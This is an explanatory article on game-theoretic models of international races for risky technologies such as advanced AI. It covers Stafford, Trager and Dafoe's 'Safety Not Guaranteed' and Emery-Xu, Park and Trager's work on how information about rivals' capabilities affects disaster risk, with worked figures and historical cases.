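# "Safety Not Guaranteed" and the Emery-Xu, Park and Trager Model of Risky Technology Races

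## Who wrote "Safety Not Guaranteed", and what game does it describe?

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, is a working paper in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It models a race between two states for a technology that could give one of them a decisive military or political advantage, but could also bring disaster on both if either deploys it too early. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager, studies the same kind of race but focuses on what each state knows about the other's capabilities. Only Trager worked on both papers. Researchers connected with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that Dafoe founded and used to direct, wrote both. GovAI's *Allan Dafoe* page lists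 his later post as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, does not seem to have been published in a journal, unlike the Emery-Xu, Park and Trager article. The paper is dated November 2022 and subtitled "International Races for Risky Technologies", while GovAI's web page gives the subtitle "International Strategic Dynamics of Risky Technology Races" with essentially the same abstract. Some version existed earlier, since the authors thank an audience at the American Political Science Association's 2021 meeting. The title page is still marked "Preliminary" and has a request not to cite or distribute the paper without permission. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a model of AI competition dated 24 September 2026, list it as a working paper of November 2022 but give a journal volume and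 page numbers for the Emery-Xu, Park and Trager article.

That article began as *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2022 draft by Emery, Park and Trager that also carried a request not to cite it. Emery-Xu then used the name Nicholas Emery. The draft refers to the Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model as separate work. After peer review, the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published the article under a new title, online on 17 November 2023 and in print in 2024.

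### Safety, performance and enmity

Stafford and colleagues open with the atomic bomb. In the summer of 1942, physicists met in secret at Berkeley to discuss how to build one. One of them, Edward Teller, realised that the explosion might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the atmosphere and destroy all complex life. Physicists later understood that his calculations were flawed, but the worry lasted until the Trinity test of 1945, the first detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States went ahead with the test partly because it had earlier feared that Nazi Germany was building a bomb.

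This story contains most of the model's elements. The Americans faced a *safety-performance tradeoff*, a choice between making a technology safer and making it more likely to win the race. More years of calculation would have made the test safer but given Germany more time. The accident Teller feared would also have been a *shared disaster*, one that ruins both the state that causes it and its rival. The paper's examples for present-day technologies are less extreme. An AI system that analyses intelligence might wrongly identify an imminent attack and recommend a pre-emptive strike that starts an unintended war, or a terrorist group might obtain a weapon of mass destruction.

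The remaining element is the fear of Germany. Stafford and colleagues use the word *enmity* for how much a state loses when its rival wins. Enmity differs between pairs of states even when the technology is the same. If the United States were developing a new weapon, they argue, Britain would be unlikely to give up safety to catch up, whereas Russia might, because it would mind an American victory far more. They add that enmity also measures how desperate a state is to win. A state with another route to security would therefore have lower enmity, however much it disliked its rival.

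### The rules of the game

In the Stafford, Trager and Dafoe game, two states play over a series of periods. At the start of each period, each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's level as well as its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption that states can see each other's levels in their own model.

The two states then choose simultaneously whether to wait or to implement the technology, which means building a version of it and using that version to seek a strategic advantage. For example, a state might mass-produce a new kind of swarming drone and threaten its rival with it. A state can implement at any capability level up to its knowledge level. *Full* implementation is at the state's knowledge level and uses the version it understands least, while *partial* implementation is one level below. A state at level 2 can therefore wait, implement partially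 or implement fully, but a state at level 1 can only wait or implement fully, because it can build only one version.

An attempt can end in three ways: the state wins the race, it causes a disaster, or nothing decisive happens and the race goes on. The third outcome can result from a technical fault, or from a rival that has a good defence or refuses to be intimidated.

The probability of disaster depends on the gap between what a state knows and what it builds. It is δ0 for full implementation and δ1, which is smaller, for partial implementation. The probability of a harmless failure depends only on capability. It is σ1 for a level 1 version and σ2, which is smaller, for a level 2 version. The remaining probability is the chance of winning. The table shows the results for a state whose attempt gets its turn. The percentages use the values from the paper's first two charts (σ1 = 0.5, σ2 =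 0.05, δ1 = 0.05) and δ0 = 0.2, which is within the range those charts cover.

| Attempt | Disaster | Harmless failure | Victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge 1, full | δ0 = 20% | σ1 = 50% | 1 − σ1 − δ0 = 30% |
| Knowledge 2, partial | δ1 = 5% | σ1 = 50% | 1 − σ1 − δ1 = 45% |
| Knowledge 2, full | δ0 = 20% | σ2 = 5% | 1 − σ2 − δ0 = 75% |

The first two rows describe versions of equal capability. Both fail harmlessly half the time, but the more knowledgeable state causes a disaster a quarter as often. Stafford and colleagues assume that the state at level 2 builds a more sophisticated machine, which performs as well as its rival's best and is safer. From the second row to the third, the chance of victory rises by 30 percentage points and the chance of disaster by 15, which illustrates the safety-performance tradeoff.

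Two restrictions on the parameters preserve the tradeoff. The authors require σ1 + δ0 to be below 1, which gives even a level 1 state some chance of winning. They also require σ1 − σ2 to exceed δ0 − δ1, so that moving from the weaker version to the stronger one removes more harmless failures than it adds disasters. Without this second condition, a state at level 2 would gain nothing from its most powerful version, so there would be no temptation to study.

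When both states implement in the same period, the one with the more capable version gets the "first shot". Its rival has a turn only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. If the two versions are equally capable, each state has a 50% chance of going first.

The first-shot rule gives a leader a reason to take more risk that has nothing to do with greed, because doing so can protect it from a reckless rival. Suppose, using the table's figures, that the leader is at level 2 and a laggard at level 1 has decided to implement. If the leader implements partially, both versions are at level 1, a coin toss decides who goes first, and the laggard has a 15% chance of causing a disaster in that period. If the leader implements fully, the laggard gets a turn only in the 5% of cases where the leader's attempt fizzles, and its chance of causing a disaster falls to 1%. The total risk for the period rises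 slightly, from about 19% to 21%. Stafford and colleagues expect their results to hold without the rule, since a state that wins in one period also prevents whatever its rival might have done later.

If the race is still open at the end of a period, each state below level 3 has a probability α of moving up one level, independently of the other. Progress costs nothing, and no state can speed it up. The paper fixes the pace to separate the decision about when to deploy from the decision about how much to spend on research.

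Level 3 is full mastery. A state at this level cannot cause a disaster and is certain to win if it gets a turn. If its rival knows less, it can guarantee that it goes first by implementing. If both states are at level 3, both implement and each wins half the time. Neither case carries any risk of disaster, so all the risk in the game comes from what states do before either reaches level 3. In an extension, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager drop the assumption that the top level is safe and report largely similar results.

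### What the states want, and what waiting adds

A state receives 0 if it wins, −e if its rival wins, and −1 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. The letter e is enmity, and it lies between 0 and 1. (A race that never ended would give each state −q, a smaller loss than defeat. This could happen only if a state that had mastered the technology declined to use it, which no sensible state in the model does.)

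The authors call the upper limit on e "an important scope condition". It means that each state would rather lose the race than share in a disaster. For example, the leaders of two rival powers might both prefer the other's hegemony to a nuclear war that annihilated both countries. If e were 1 or more, a state facing certain defeat would have nothing to lose from an attempt, however dangerous, and there would be little left to analyse.

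When e is below 1, whether a state gambles depends on the odds. Suppose a state at level 1 is sure to lose unless it acts now. Accepting defeat gives it −e. With the odds in the table, an attempt brings disaster 20% of the time and defeat 50% of the time, for an expected payoff of −0.2 − 0.5e. The attempt is the better choice when e exceeds 0.4. A state with an enmity of 0.3 therefore concedes, while one with an enmity of 0.6 accepts a 20% chance of disaster, even though it considers disaster worse than losing.

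Unlike in simpler arms races, states in this game can also wait. In most formal models of arms races, as Stafford and colleagues point out, nothing accumulates from one period to the next. Economists' models of patent races do include progress over time and firms that become discouraged when they fall behind, but the waste in them comes largely from research spending by firms that win no prize. Firms in those models don't have to choose between using a half-understood invention today and a safe one later. Fudenberg and Koh likewise describe the paper as a dynamic race in which waiting permits further learning.

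Waiting is attractive because it leads to a technology that harms nobody, but the rival is learning too. If α is 0.25, as in the paper's first two charts, and a leader at level 2 and a laggard at level 1 both wait for one period, the leader has a 25% chance of reaching level 3, which guarantees victory. There is a 19% chance that the laggard draws level and a 56% chance that nothing changes. If both kept waiting to the end, there would be no disaster, and the laggard would win about one race in five. Each state has to weigh these odds against those of an immediate attempt, and against the chance that its rival will stop waiting first.

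### Which outcomes the paper reports

"Safety Not Guaranteed" predicts what the states will do by looking for equilibria. An equilibrium is a pair of plans, one for each state, such that neither state would gain by changing only its own plan. It need not be good for anyone. For example, if two states tied at level 2 both plan to wait for level 3, each has an even chance of winning and runs no risk, so each expects a payoff of −e/2. If one of them instead makes a single partial attempt, then with the table's figures it wins at once 45% of the time, causes a disaster 5% of the time, and otherwise returns to waiting. Its expected payoff is −0.05 − e/4, which is better than −e/2 whenever the enmity e is above 0.2. At an enmity of 0.3, mutual waiting is therefore not an equilibrium, even though both states would do better if they could commit to it.

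Stafford and colleagues restrict their search for equilibria in two main ways. They consider only symmetric equilibria, in which both states follow the same plan and behave differently only because they occupy different positions. A plan may also depend only on the two states' current knowledge levels, so a state cannot reward its rival for past restraint or punish it for past recklessness. (The technical name is a symmetric pure-strategy Markov-perfect equilibrium. "Pure" means that states do not randomise, and "perfect" means that the plan must make sense from every position the race could reach.) They note that this approach is fairly standard in work on arms races and directs attention to things a policy could change, such as the cost of losing or the chance of an accident. Ignoring past behaviour also rules out cooperation sustained by threats, which they leave to later research.

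Under these restrictions, a plan consists of three numbers, the levels at which a state implements when it leads, when it lags, and when the two states are tied at level 2. "Safety Not Guaranteed" calls the position with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1 the *gap*, and the position with both at level 2 the *tie*. Under the plan (2, 1, 2), a state implements fully in every position. Under (0, 0, 1), it waits while there is a gap and implements partially in a tie. There are 18 such plans, and for each one that is an equilibrium, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager can compute the *disaster risk*, the probability that the race eventually ends in a disaster. It differs from δ0 and δ1, which apply to a single attempt.

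When several plans are equilibria for the same parameters, the paper reports the one with the lowest disaster risk. Its results about when a lead or a safer technology makes a race more dangerous therefore compare best cases. The authors concede that real rivals may fail to coordinate on the safer plan. In their computations, the gap in risk between the safest and most dangerous equilibria is largest when the temptation to cut corners is moderate, because each state then holds back only if it expects the other to do the same.

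## When does a technological lead, or a safer technology, make the race more dangerous?

In the Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model, a technological lead makes the race more dangerous when the laggard would lose a great deal if defeated and already has a technology that might win. Making the technology safer can also raise the risk of disaster, if the two states had been holding back because of its dangers. Both results depend on each state comparing what it would lose if defeated with the proportion of attempts that end in disaster.

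### A lead over a capable rival

The first result compares a race that starts from a gap with one that starts from a tie. Which has the higher disaster risk depends on enmity, e, multiplied by low-tech performance, 1 − σ1, which is the chance that an attempt with the level 1 version ends the race, by victory or disaster. Proposition 2 in the paper by Stafford and colleagues divides the values of this product into three ranges:

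- If e(1 − σ1) is 2δ1 or less, neither position carries any risk, because both states wait for full mastery.
- If e(1 − σ1) is above 2δ1 but no higher than a threshold τ, the tie is riskier.
- If e(1 − σ1) is above τ, the gap is riskier.

The lower boundary follows from the choice facing two tied states, each of which expects −e/2 if both wait. Suppose one of them instead keeps implementing partially until the race ends. Each attempt ends the race with probability 1 − σ1 and causes a disaster with probability δ1, so a proportion δ1/(1 − σ1) of the race-ending attempts are disasters. The rest are victories, which have a payoff of 0, so the state expects −δ1/(1 − σ1). (This ignores the chance that someone reaches level 3 in the meantime, but a single attempt followed by waiting gives the same condition.) Waiting is therefore at least as good when e/2 ≤ δ1/(1 − σ1), or equivalently when e(1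 − σ1) ≤ 2δ1.

If a laggard expects to lose the race by waiting, its loss from waiting is e, twice that of a tied state, but an attempt carries the higher risk δ0. By the same reasoning, it gambles when e is greater than δ0/(1 − σ1).

The paper's third chart uses δ1 = 0.01, δ0 = 0.11, σ2 = 0.75 and α = 0.01. With these values, the model's restrictions allow a low-tech performance between 0.11 and 0.15. The chart shows only which position is safer. The risks in the table are calculated from the paper's parameters, with a low-tech performance of 0.14.

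| Enmity | What the states do in a gap | Disaster risk from a gap | Disaster risk from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.14 | Both wait | 0% | 0% |
| 0.14 to 0.16 | Both wait | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.16 to 0.79 | Leader implements partially, laggard waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Above 0.79 | Leader implements partially, laggard fully | 41% | 6.8% |

In the last row, of the laggard's attempts that end the race, 11 in 14 are disasters and 3 in 14 are victories. It still makes these attempts because accepting defeat would be worse. If it catches up, it can build an equally capable but safer version, with which only 1 in 14 of the attempts that end the race is a disaster. It also has an even chance of winning, so it has less reason to take desperate risks.

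A laggard with a poor enough technology gives up instead. When low-tech performance is close to its minimum of 0.11, almost every race-ending attempt is a disaster, so the laggard won't risk one at any enmity below 1. Stafford and colleagues compare the three positions to runners near the end of a race. Those who are neck and neck don't cheat if they are likely enough to be caught, and those far behind accept that they have lost. A runner who is somewhat behind can still win, but only by cheating.

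Cabral and Anderson's *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, an earlier paper on contests, contains a similar idea. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. Their risks affect only who is ahead, whereas a gamble by the laggard in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model can ruin both sides. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural support, since participants who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

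In the table, a tie is riskier than a gap by only about a tenth of a percentage point for most of the middle range, whereas a laggard that gambles multiplies the risk by six. The difference between a tie and a gap is larger in the paper's first chart, where knowledge grows faster. There, at an enmity of 0.3 and a full implementation risk above about 20%, the calculated risk is about 9% for a tie and about 4% for a gap.

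Stafford and colleagues prove Proposition 2 only under certain conditions. Partial implementation risk, δ1, must be low enough. Full implementation risk, δ0, must be intermediate, low enough that a sufficiently desperate and capable laggard will accept it but high enough that tied states prefer the safer version. The rate of progress, α, must be either low enough or high enough, probably because a laggard gains little by waiting at either extreme. If progress is slow, the leader's attempts are likely to end the race before the laggard catches up, and if it is fast, the leader soon reaches level 3.

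These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If δ1 is high enough, tied states don't implement at all, so the tie carries no risk and the gap is at least as dangerous. If both δ0 and δ1 are low, states implement fully in every position, yet the tie is still safer when enmity and low-tech performance are high, because a second state at level 2 makes it more likely that someone wins or reaches full mastery before a disaster. The paper's computations over a wide range of other values also mostly support the result, although it seems to require that the high-tech version perform reasonably well and that δ0 and δ1 not differ too much.

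### Safety improvements that raise the risk

The second result concerns a change in full implementation risk, δ0. Reducing this risk makes each full implementation less likely to end in disaster, but states may also start to implement fully when they would previously have used a safer version or waited. Stafford and colleagues call this second effect *risk compensation*. They distinguish it from moral hazard, in which someone takes more risk because the harm would fall on somebody else. In risk compensation, a state takes more risk because disaster is less likely, though it would harm that state as much as before.

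The paper's first two charts show the lowest disaster risk attainable in equilibrium for a race that starts with a gap between the states. At an enmity of 0.3, the states' behaviour changes at two points as full implementation risk rises. The thresholds below come from the paper, but the disaster risks are calculated from its parameters.

- Below about 17%, both states implement fully in every position. Disaster risk rises with full implementation risk and reaches about 18%.
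- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader implements only partially, but both implement fully if they become tied. Disaster risk falls to about 9% and then rises slightly, to about 10%.
- Above about 20%, both wait while there is a gap and implement partially in a tie. Disaster risk falls to about 4% and stays there, because nobody uses the riskiest version any more.

At the second threshold, the leader switches from partial implementation to waiting, even though its own partial attempts are as safe as before. Waiting gives the laggard more time to catch up, but the leader now has less to lose from a tie because both states would then implement only partially.

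Safety research moves a technology through these ranges in the opposite direction, from high risk to low. Suppose it cuts full implementation risk from 30% to 19%. At an enmity of 0.3, the states had been avoiding full implementation, but the improvement makes them willing to implement fully in a tie, and the disaster risk rises from about 4% to 10%. At an enmity of 0.6, both states were already implementing fully, so their behaviour does not change and the disaster risk falls from about 32% to 20%, which is still higher than in the less hostile race. This is why Stafford and colleagues conclude that safety gains are more likely to help when enmity is high.

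Even a large improvement may not make up for the lost caution. At an enmity of 0.3, reducing full implementation risk to 5%, the lowest value on the chart, leaves a disaster risk of about 5%. This is slightly higher than the 4% the states faced when the technology was too dangerous to use at full capability.

"Safety Not Guaranteed" proves this result for the tie in Proposition 1 and relies on numerical computation for the gap. Under the proposition, if low-tech performance is in an intermediate range and partial implementation risk is low enough, the lowest attainable disaster risk rises with full implementation risk up to a threshold, then drops to a constant.

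### Do the results survive changes to the model?

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe extend the model in three ways. In the first, a disaster harms only the state that causes it. A state then has no reason to take risks to forestall a rival's accident, but it still wants to win, and Propositions 1 and 2 continue to hold. Their example of such private harm is the American military's rapid move from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil caused more than 15,000 deaths.

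The second extension removes the safe final level, so full implementation at level 3 is as dangerous as at any other level and there is less reason to wait. In this version, disaster risk still rises and then falls as full implementation risk increases. A two-level gap is more dangerous than a one-level gap or a tie when enmity and low-tech performance are both high, but it is the safest of the three when either is low.

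The third extension adds more racers. With three states, the safest combination is one leader and two laggards when enmity or low-tech performance is relatively low, and a three-way tie when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either.

### What the authors advise

The most general advice in "Safety Not Guaranteed" is to reduce enmity. In the model, lower enmity never raises the lowest attainable disaster risk and often reduces it, whereas the effects of most other changes depend on the circumstances. Stafford and colleagues suggest institutions that build trust between rivals, and a mix of rewards and penalties to discourage both sides from deploying an especially risky technology.

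Their advice about leads is more tentative. Suppose that animosity between the United States and China grows while one of them is ahead in autonomous weapons and the other is willing to gamble. The model implies that third countries could make the world safer either by helping the laggard catch up, so that it could compete without being reckless, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against generalizing too much from this, and say that changing the gap may not be the best option even for the third countries. They see the result mainly as a way to identify dangerous moments in a race.

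This caution seems justified, because the same intervention can make things worse. Help that makes a hopeless laggard capable, but doesn't bring it level with the leader, may produce the kind of rival that gambles. The authors make a similar point about espionage. If secrets become hard to keep, some rivals will draw level and become more careful, but some incapable laggards will become capable. A leader may also take more risks while its advantage lasts. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) explore a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology.

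Stafford and colleagues suggest that scientists should sometimes wait to share safety research until it makes a powerful technology substantially safer. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have so far refrained from fielding, partly for fear of accidental escalation. A partial advance in safety might persuade governments that such weapons were safe enough while large risks remained. Researchers could also work on the safety of a less powerful version, to encourage states to choose it instead. Stafford and colleagues stress that safety research, or sharing it, is not always harmful. It reduces the danger where enmity is high and states would deploy the technology anyway.

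Applying this advice would require knowing which range a real technology is in, and the model's parameters are hard to measure for an autonomous weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, including Trager, took a more practical approach in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They considered whether joint safety research might advance dangerous capabilities generally, help a rival in particular, expose sensitive information or create openings for sabotage. On the first risk, they note that safety advances can make a system more suitable for deployment, which is similar to the worry about risk compensation. They judged methods for verifying claims about AI systems, and shared protocols, easier to cooperate on than shared infrastructure or evaluations.

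### How much depends on the assumptions?

Risk compensation depends heavily on the decision to report only the safest equilibrium. For two states tied at level 2, with an enmity of 0.3 and the other values from the first chart, calculation shows that full implementation by both is an equilibrium at every level of full implementation risk on that chart. A state that held back alone would give its rival the first shot and would probably lose. If the states were stuck in this equilibrium, safety improvements could not make them any less cautious, so every improvement would reduce the disaster risk. Proposition 1 therefore describes rivals that manage to coordinate on restraint when restraint is possible. The argument about capable laggards depends less on this choice of equilibrium, because at the highest levels of enmity and low-tech performance in the third chart, the laggard gambles in every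 equilibrium.

Whether rivals can coordinate in this way may depend on how quickly they can observe each other's decisions. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that can permanently stop developing a technology. When the danger is high relative to the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does too. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms succeed in coordinating if each sees immediately when the other stops, but that racing forever can also be an equilibrium if they find out slowly.

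The model also simplifies by fixing the pace of research. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose how fast to develop their technology while safety knowledge advances at a constant rate. Danger arises when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what current safety knowledge can handle. If the resulting hazard is low, mutual racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and at high levels only restraint is. The behaviour behind risk compensation, taking less care when the hazard is lower, therefore also appears when firms choose their own pace.

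Their model, however, allows a distinction that is not possible in the Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model. Reducing the hazard of a technology that has outrun safety knowledge favours racing, but faster growth in safety knowledge favours restraint, because a firm that stays within the safe limit gives up less growth. The case for delaying the sharing of safety research may therefore depend on whether the research makes reckless development less dangerous or careful development faster. The argument about capable laggards has no direct counterpart in their model, because a laggard creates no danger until it overtakes the leader.

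"Safety Not Guaranteed" also assumes that research costs nothing. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that if competing became expensive enough, a state might implement a risky technology just to end the race. They expect this to be rare, because states usually have other ways to seek an advantage and cannot easily move a large share of their resources into research. Costly research might also affect how dangerous a gap is compared with a tie. In the laboratory experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players invested most when tied and least when behind.

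In the model, a laggard can stop making attempts, but the leader must still implement the technology successfully to win. Stafford and colleagues expect that if a large enough lead could end the race, effort and corner-cutting would peak just before the laggard gave up. They compare such a race to the one in Hörner's *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (2004), where competition is not generally fiercest when the rivals are closest. In *Hail Mary Pass*, Liu (2023) found a pattern much like the one Stafford and colleagues expect, using a model of contests in which players exert effort and can drop out. A follower quits once the leader is far enough ahead, but before that it tries risky moves, however poor their returns. If those returns are moderate, the leader also takes the risky option when its rival is close to quitting.

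## Is a race safer when rivals know each other's capabilities?

Real technology programmes are often secret, unlike those in the Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model. The Soviet Union, for example, developed biological weapons in closed cities that most maps left out. In the Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model, openness about capabilities can make a race safer when luck plays a large part in the result, but more dangerous when the better performer is almost certain to win. Their model generalises an older one in which luck plays no part.

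### A race that the best performer always wins

The older model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. *Racing to the Precipice* describes teams racing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and an upper limit μ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions reduce its performance to x − s, and the team with the highest performance always wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

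A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. These are the payoffs in the Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model with 1 added to each, which does not change any team's decisions. Because a team can gain at most one unit of performance by abandoning safety, μ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three information scenarios. The risks below are calculated from their formulas for two teams, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 3.

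| What the teams know | Safety level of the winner | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | min(1, μ/2e) | 0% |
| Their own capability (private) | min(1, x/(1 + e)) | 13% |
| Both capabilities (public) | min(1, Δ/e), for a lead of Δ | 27% |

With no information, both teams choose the same safety level. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. But it also takes an extra risk of ε in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/2e, which is about 1.7 in this example. Since safety cannot exceed 1, both teams are completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues thought this scenario was close to AI research at the time, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

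When each team knows only its own capability, a capable team expects to win even if it is careful, while a weak one takes risks. In the example, a team with a capability of 1.9 or more takes no risk. A disaster is possible only if both teams fall below that level, which happens in 40% of races. The winner's average risk in those races is one third, which gives the overall disaster risk of 13%.

Under public information, the leader's safety depends only on its lead. If the leader chooses safety s, a laggard that is behind by Δ must reduce its own safety to s − Δ to catch up, and its expected payoff from winning is then also s − Δ. Conceding gives it (1 − e)s, which is at least as good when s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e. When e is 0.9, a lead of 0.45 allows a safety level of only 0.5. The lead is too small for complete safety in 51% of races, and the average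 risk in those races is 53%.

Armstrong and colleagues call this pattern "the curse of too much information". Ignorance of all capabilities is always safest in their model, but public information can be safer than private when both enmity and the importance of capability (μ) are low. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the calculated risk is 42% under public information and 56% under private. They suggest encouraging teams to share more in such cases and to keep their knowledge private when either is higher, though they warn that secrecy can also prevent the trust that an agreement would need.

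Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when capabilities are public or when nobody knows them. When capabilities are private, adding teams can make it safer if μ is high, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the formula gives a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

### What changes when luck matters

Emery and colleagues objected in their 2022 draft that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result relies on two extreme assumptions. The first is that even the smallest performance advantage guarantees victory. The second is that only the winner can cause a disaster.

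In the published article, Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the same capabilities, safety levels and payoffs for a race between two states, and write enmity as η. They replace certain victory with a logistic contest, in which a state whose performance is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)). The parameter m is decisiveness. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time when m is 5 and 99% of the time when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each state maximises

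sᵢ × Pr(i wins) + (1 − η) × sⱼ × Pr(j wins),

where i is the state itself and j its rival.

Decisiveness is high when everyone knows what it takes to succeed, as with a new version of an existing technology. The draft by Emery and colleagues applies this to advanced AI. If developers can build it by running known algorithms on ever more computing power, a lead in computing power may decide who wins. If nobody knows which algorithms will work, a lead matters less. Unpredictable progress could therefore make developers more careful.

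Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that disaster risk rises with decisiveness in the no-information and private-information scenarios, whenever the risk is not zero. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher as decisiveness approaches infinity than as it approaches zero. In their simulations, risk rises steeply, then declines slightly once decisiveness (m) passes about 20.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also prove that the no-information scenario is never riskier than the private-information scenario. A state that knows nothing about its own capability is as likely to be the leader as the laggard, so it cannot limit its risk-taking to cases in which it is weak. At the values in the article's main chart, μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, their formula for the no-information scenario gives zero risk until m reaches about 4.8, after which the risk climbs towards 20%. The comparison between no information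 and public information is less well established. The 2022 draft states that no information is never riskier than public information, but supports this with graphs for selected values instead of a full proof. The article says only that no information is safer for much of the range.

Whether public or private information is safer depends on decisiveness. In the same chart, public information is safer when m is below about 6 and riskier just above it. When m is 4, the draft's figures imply a disaster risk of 31% under public information and 36% under private. When m is 7, the risks are 47% and 45%. (The draft gives the enmity for these figures as 0.2, but they fit the chart's value of 0.9.) These differences are modest compared with the effect of decisiveness.

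High decisiveness does not always make openness the more dangerous option. In an August 2023 manuscript of the article, Emery-Xu and colleagues mark the private and public scenarios as equal in the limit of perfect decisiveness, and calculation gives about 49.5% for both. At an enmity of 0.9, μ = 1.44 is in fact the boundary in that limit. Above it, as in the earlier example with μ = 3, public information is riskier, and below it private information is. (The article's formula for the boundary would put it near 2.8, but contains a cube where integrating the two risks gives a square. Even the corrected formula applies only when μ is at least 1 + η.)

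### Close rivals and distant rivals

States that learn their rivals' capabilities have less reason to compete if they find that they are far apart in capability, but more reason to cut corners on safety if they find that they are close.

The effect on close rivals is easiest to see when the two states are exactly level. If one state reduces its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by εm/4. Winning instead of losing is worth η × s, but the reduction again adds a risk of ε in half of all races. The states therefore choose s = 2/(ηm), or complete safety if this value is more than 1. Doubling decisiveness has the same effect on them as doubling enmity.

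The table shows the disaster risk under public information at an enmity of 0.9, calculated from the model's equilibrium conditions.

| Decisiveness (m) | Two level states | Leader ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 9% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% |

When m is 5, a leader that is ahead by 1 is completely safe. The laggard chooses a safety level of only 0.34, but it wins 16% of the time, so the overall risk is low. When m is 2, the race between level states is the safer one. Level states gain too little from reducing safety to do it, while a laggard still lowers its safety to 0.72 because it would otherwise have little chance of winning.

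Under private information, states cannot respond to the gap in this way. A weak state does not know whether its rival is far ahead or equally weak, so it takes risks in either case, and it keeps taking them as the race becomes less decisive. In the draft's figures, risk falls by 16 percentage points between m = 7 and m = 4 under public information, but by only about half as much under private information. This is why public information becomes the safer option as luck becomes more important.

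Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should be more open about their capabilities early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and that secrecy is safer near the end. They also warn that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress can increase risk, because states that believe them will expect to gain more by cutting corners. The advice may be hard to follow, because a state that reveals its capabilities early cannot take that information back when the race becomes decisive. The model doesn't cover this problem, since it has a single round in which decisiveness is fixed, both states know its value, and neither chooses what to reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest relaxing all three assumptions in further research.

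### When the loser can also cause a disaster

The article's first extension drops the second assumption that Emery and colleagues had criticised, that only the winner's safety matters. Technology races often involve a series of tests, and the eventual loser may already have carried out dangerous ones. Overall safety therefore becomes a weighted average, γ times the winner's safety plus (1 − γ) times the loser's, with γ between 0.5 and 1.

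Risk rises in all three information scenarios as the loser's safety matters more, partly because safety becomes a public good. A state that takes precautions still lowers its chance of winning, but receives less of the benefit when it does win. With no information, μ = 1.44, η = 0.9 and m = 10, the article's formula gives a disaster risk of 11% if only the winner's safety matters and 51% if both states' safety matters equally. When states know something about their capabilities, risk also rises because losers tend to be less capable than winners and to have taken fewer precautions, so giving their choices more weight lowers the average level of safety. The draft suggests that rules involving several countries may be necessary in such cases, because regulating only the likely winner would leave much of the danger unaddressed.

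Higher enmity does not increase safety in any of the scenarios. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity depends on the technology as well as on the relationship between the states. Even bitter rivals would lose little by being second to develop a slightly better fighter jet, so they have little reason to take great risks for it. Enmity does the most harm when decisiveness is high and the loser's safety matters. A race can then be close to maximum danger even if the states are only moderately hostile.

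The last extension lets states differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager expect democracies to mind more than autocracies, since research on war finds that democracies take more care to avoid casualties. If so, races involving autocracies are more dangerous, and a democracy will choose less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. The model assumes this difference and shows how it would affect a race.

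### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases, classified by the size of the gap between the states and by whether capabilities were public.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South African nuclear programme: low risk | Intercontinental missile race: high risk |
| Public information | Space Race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

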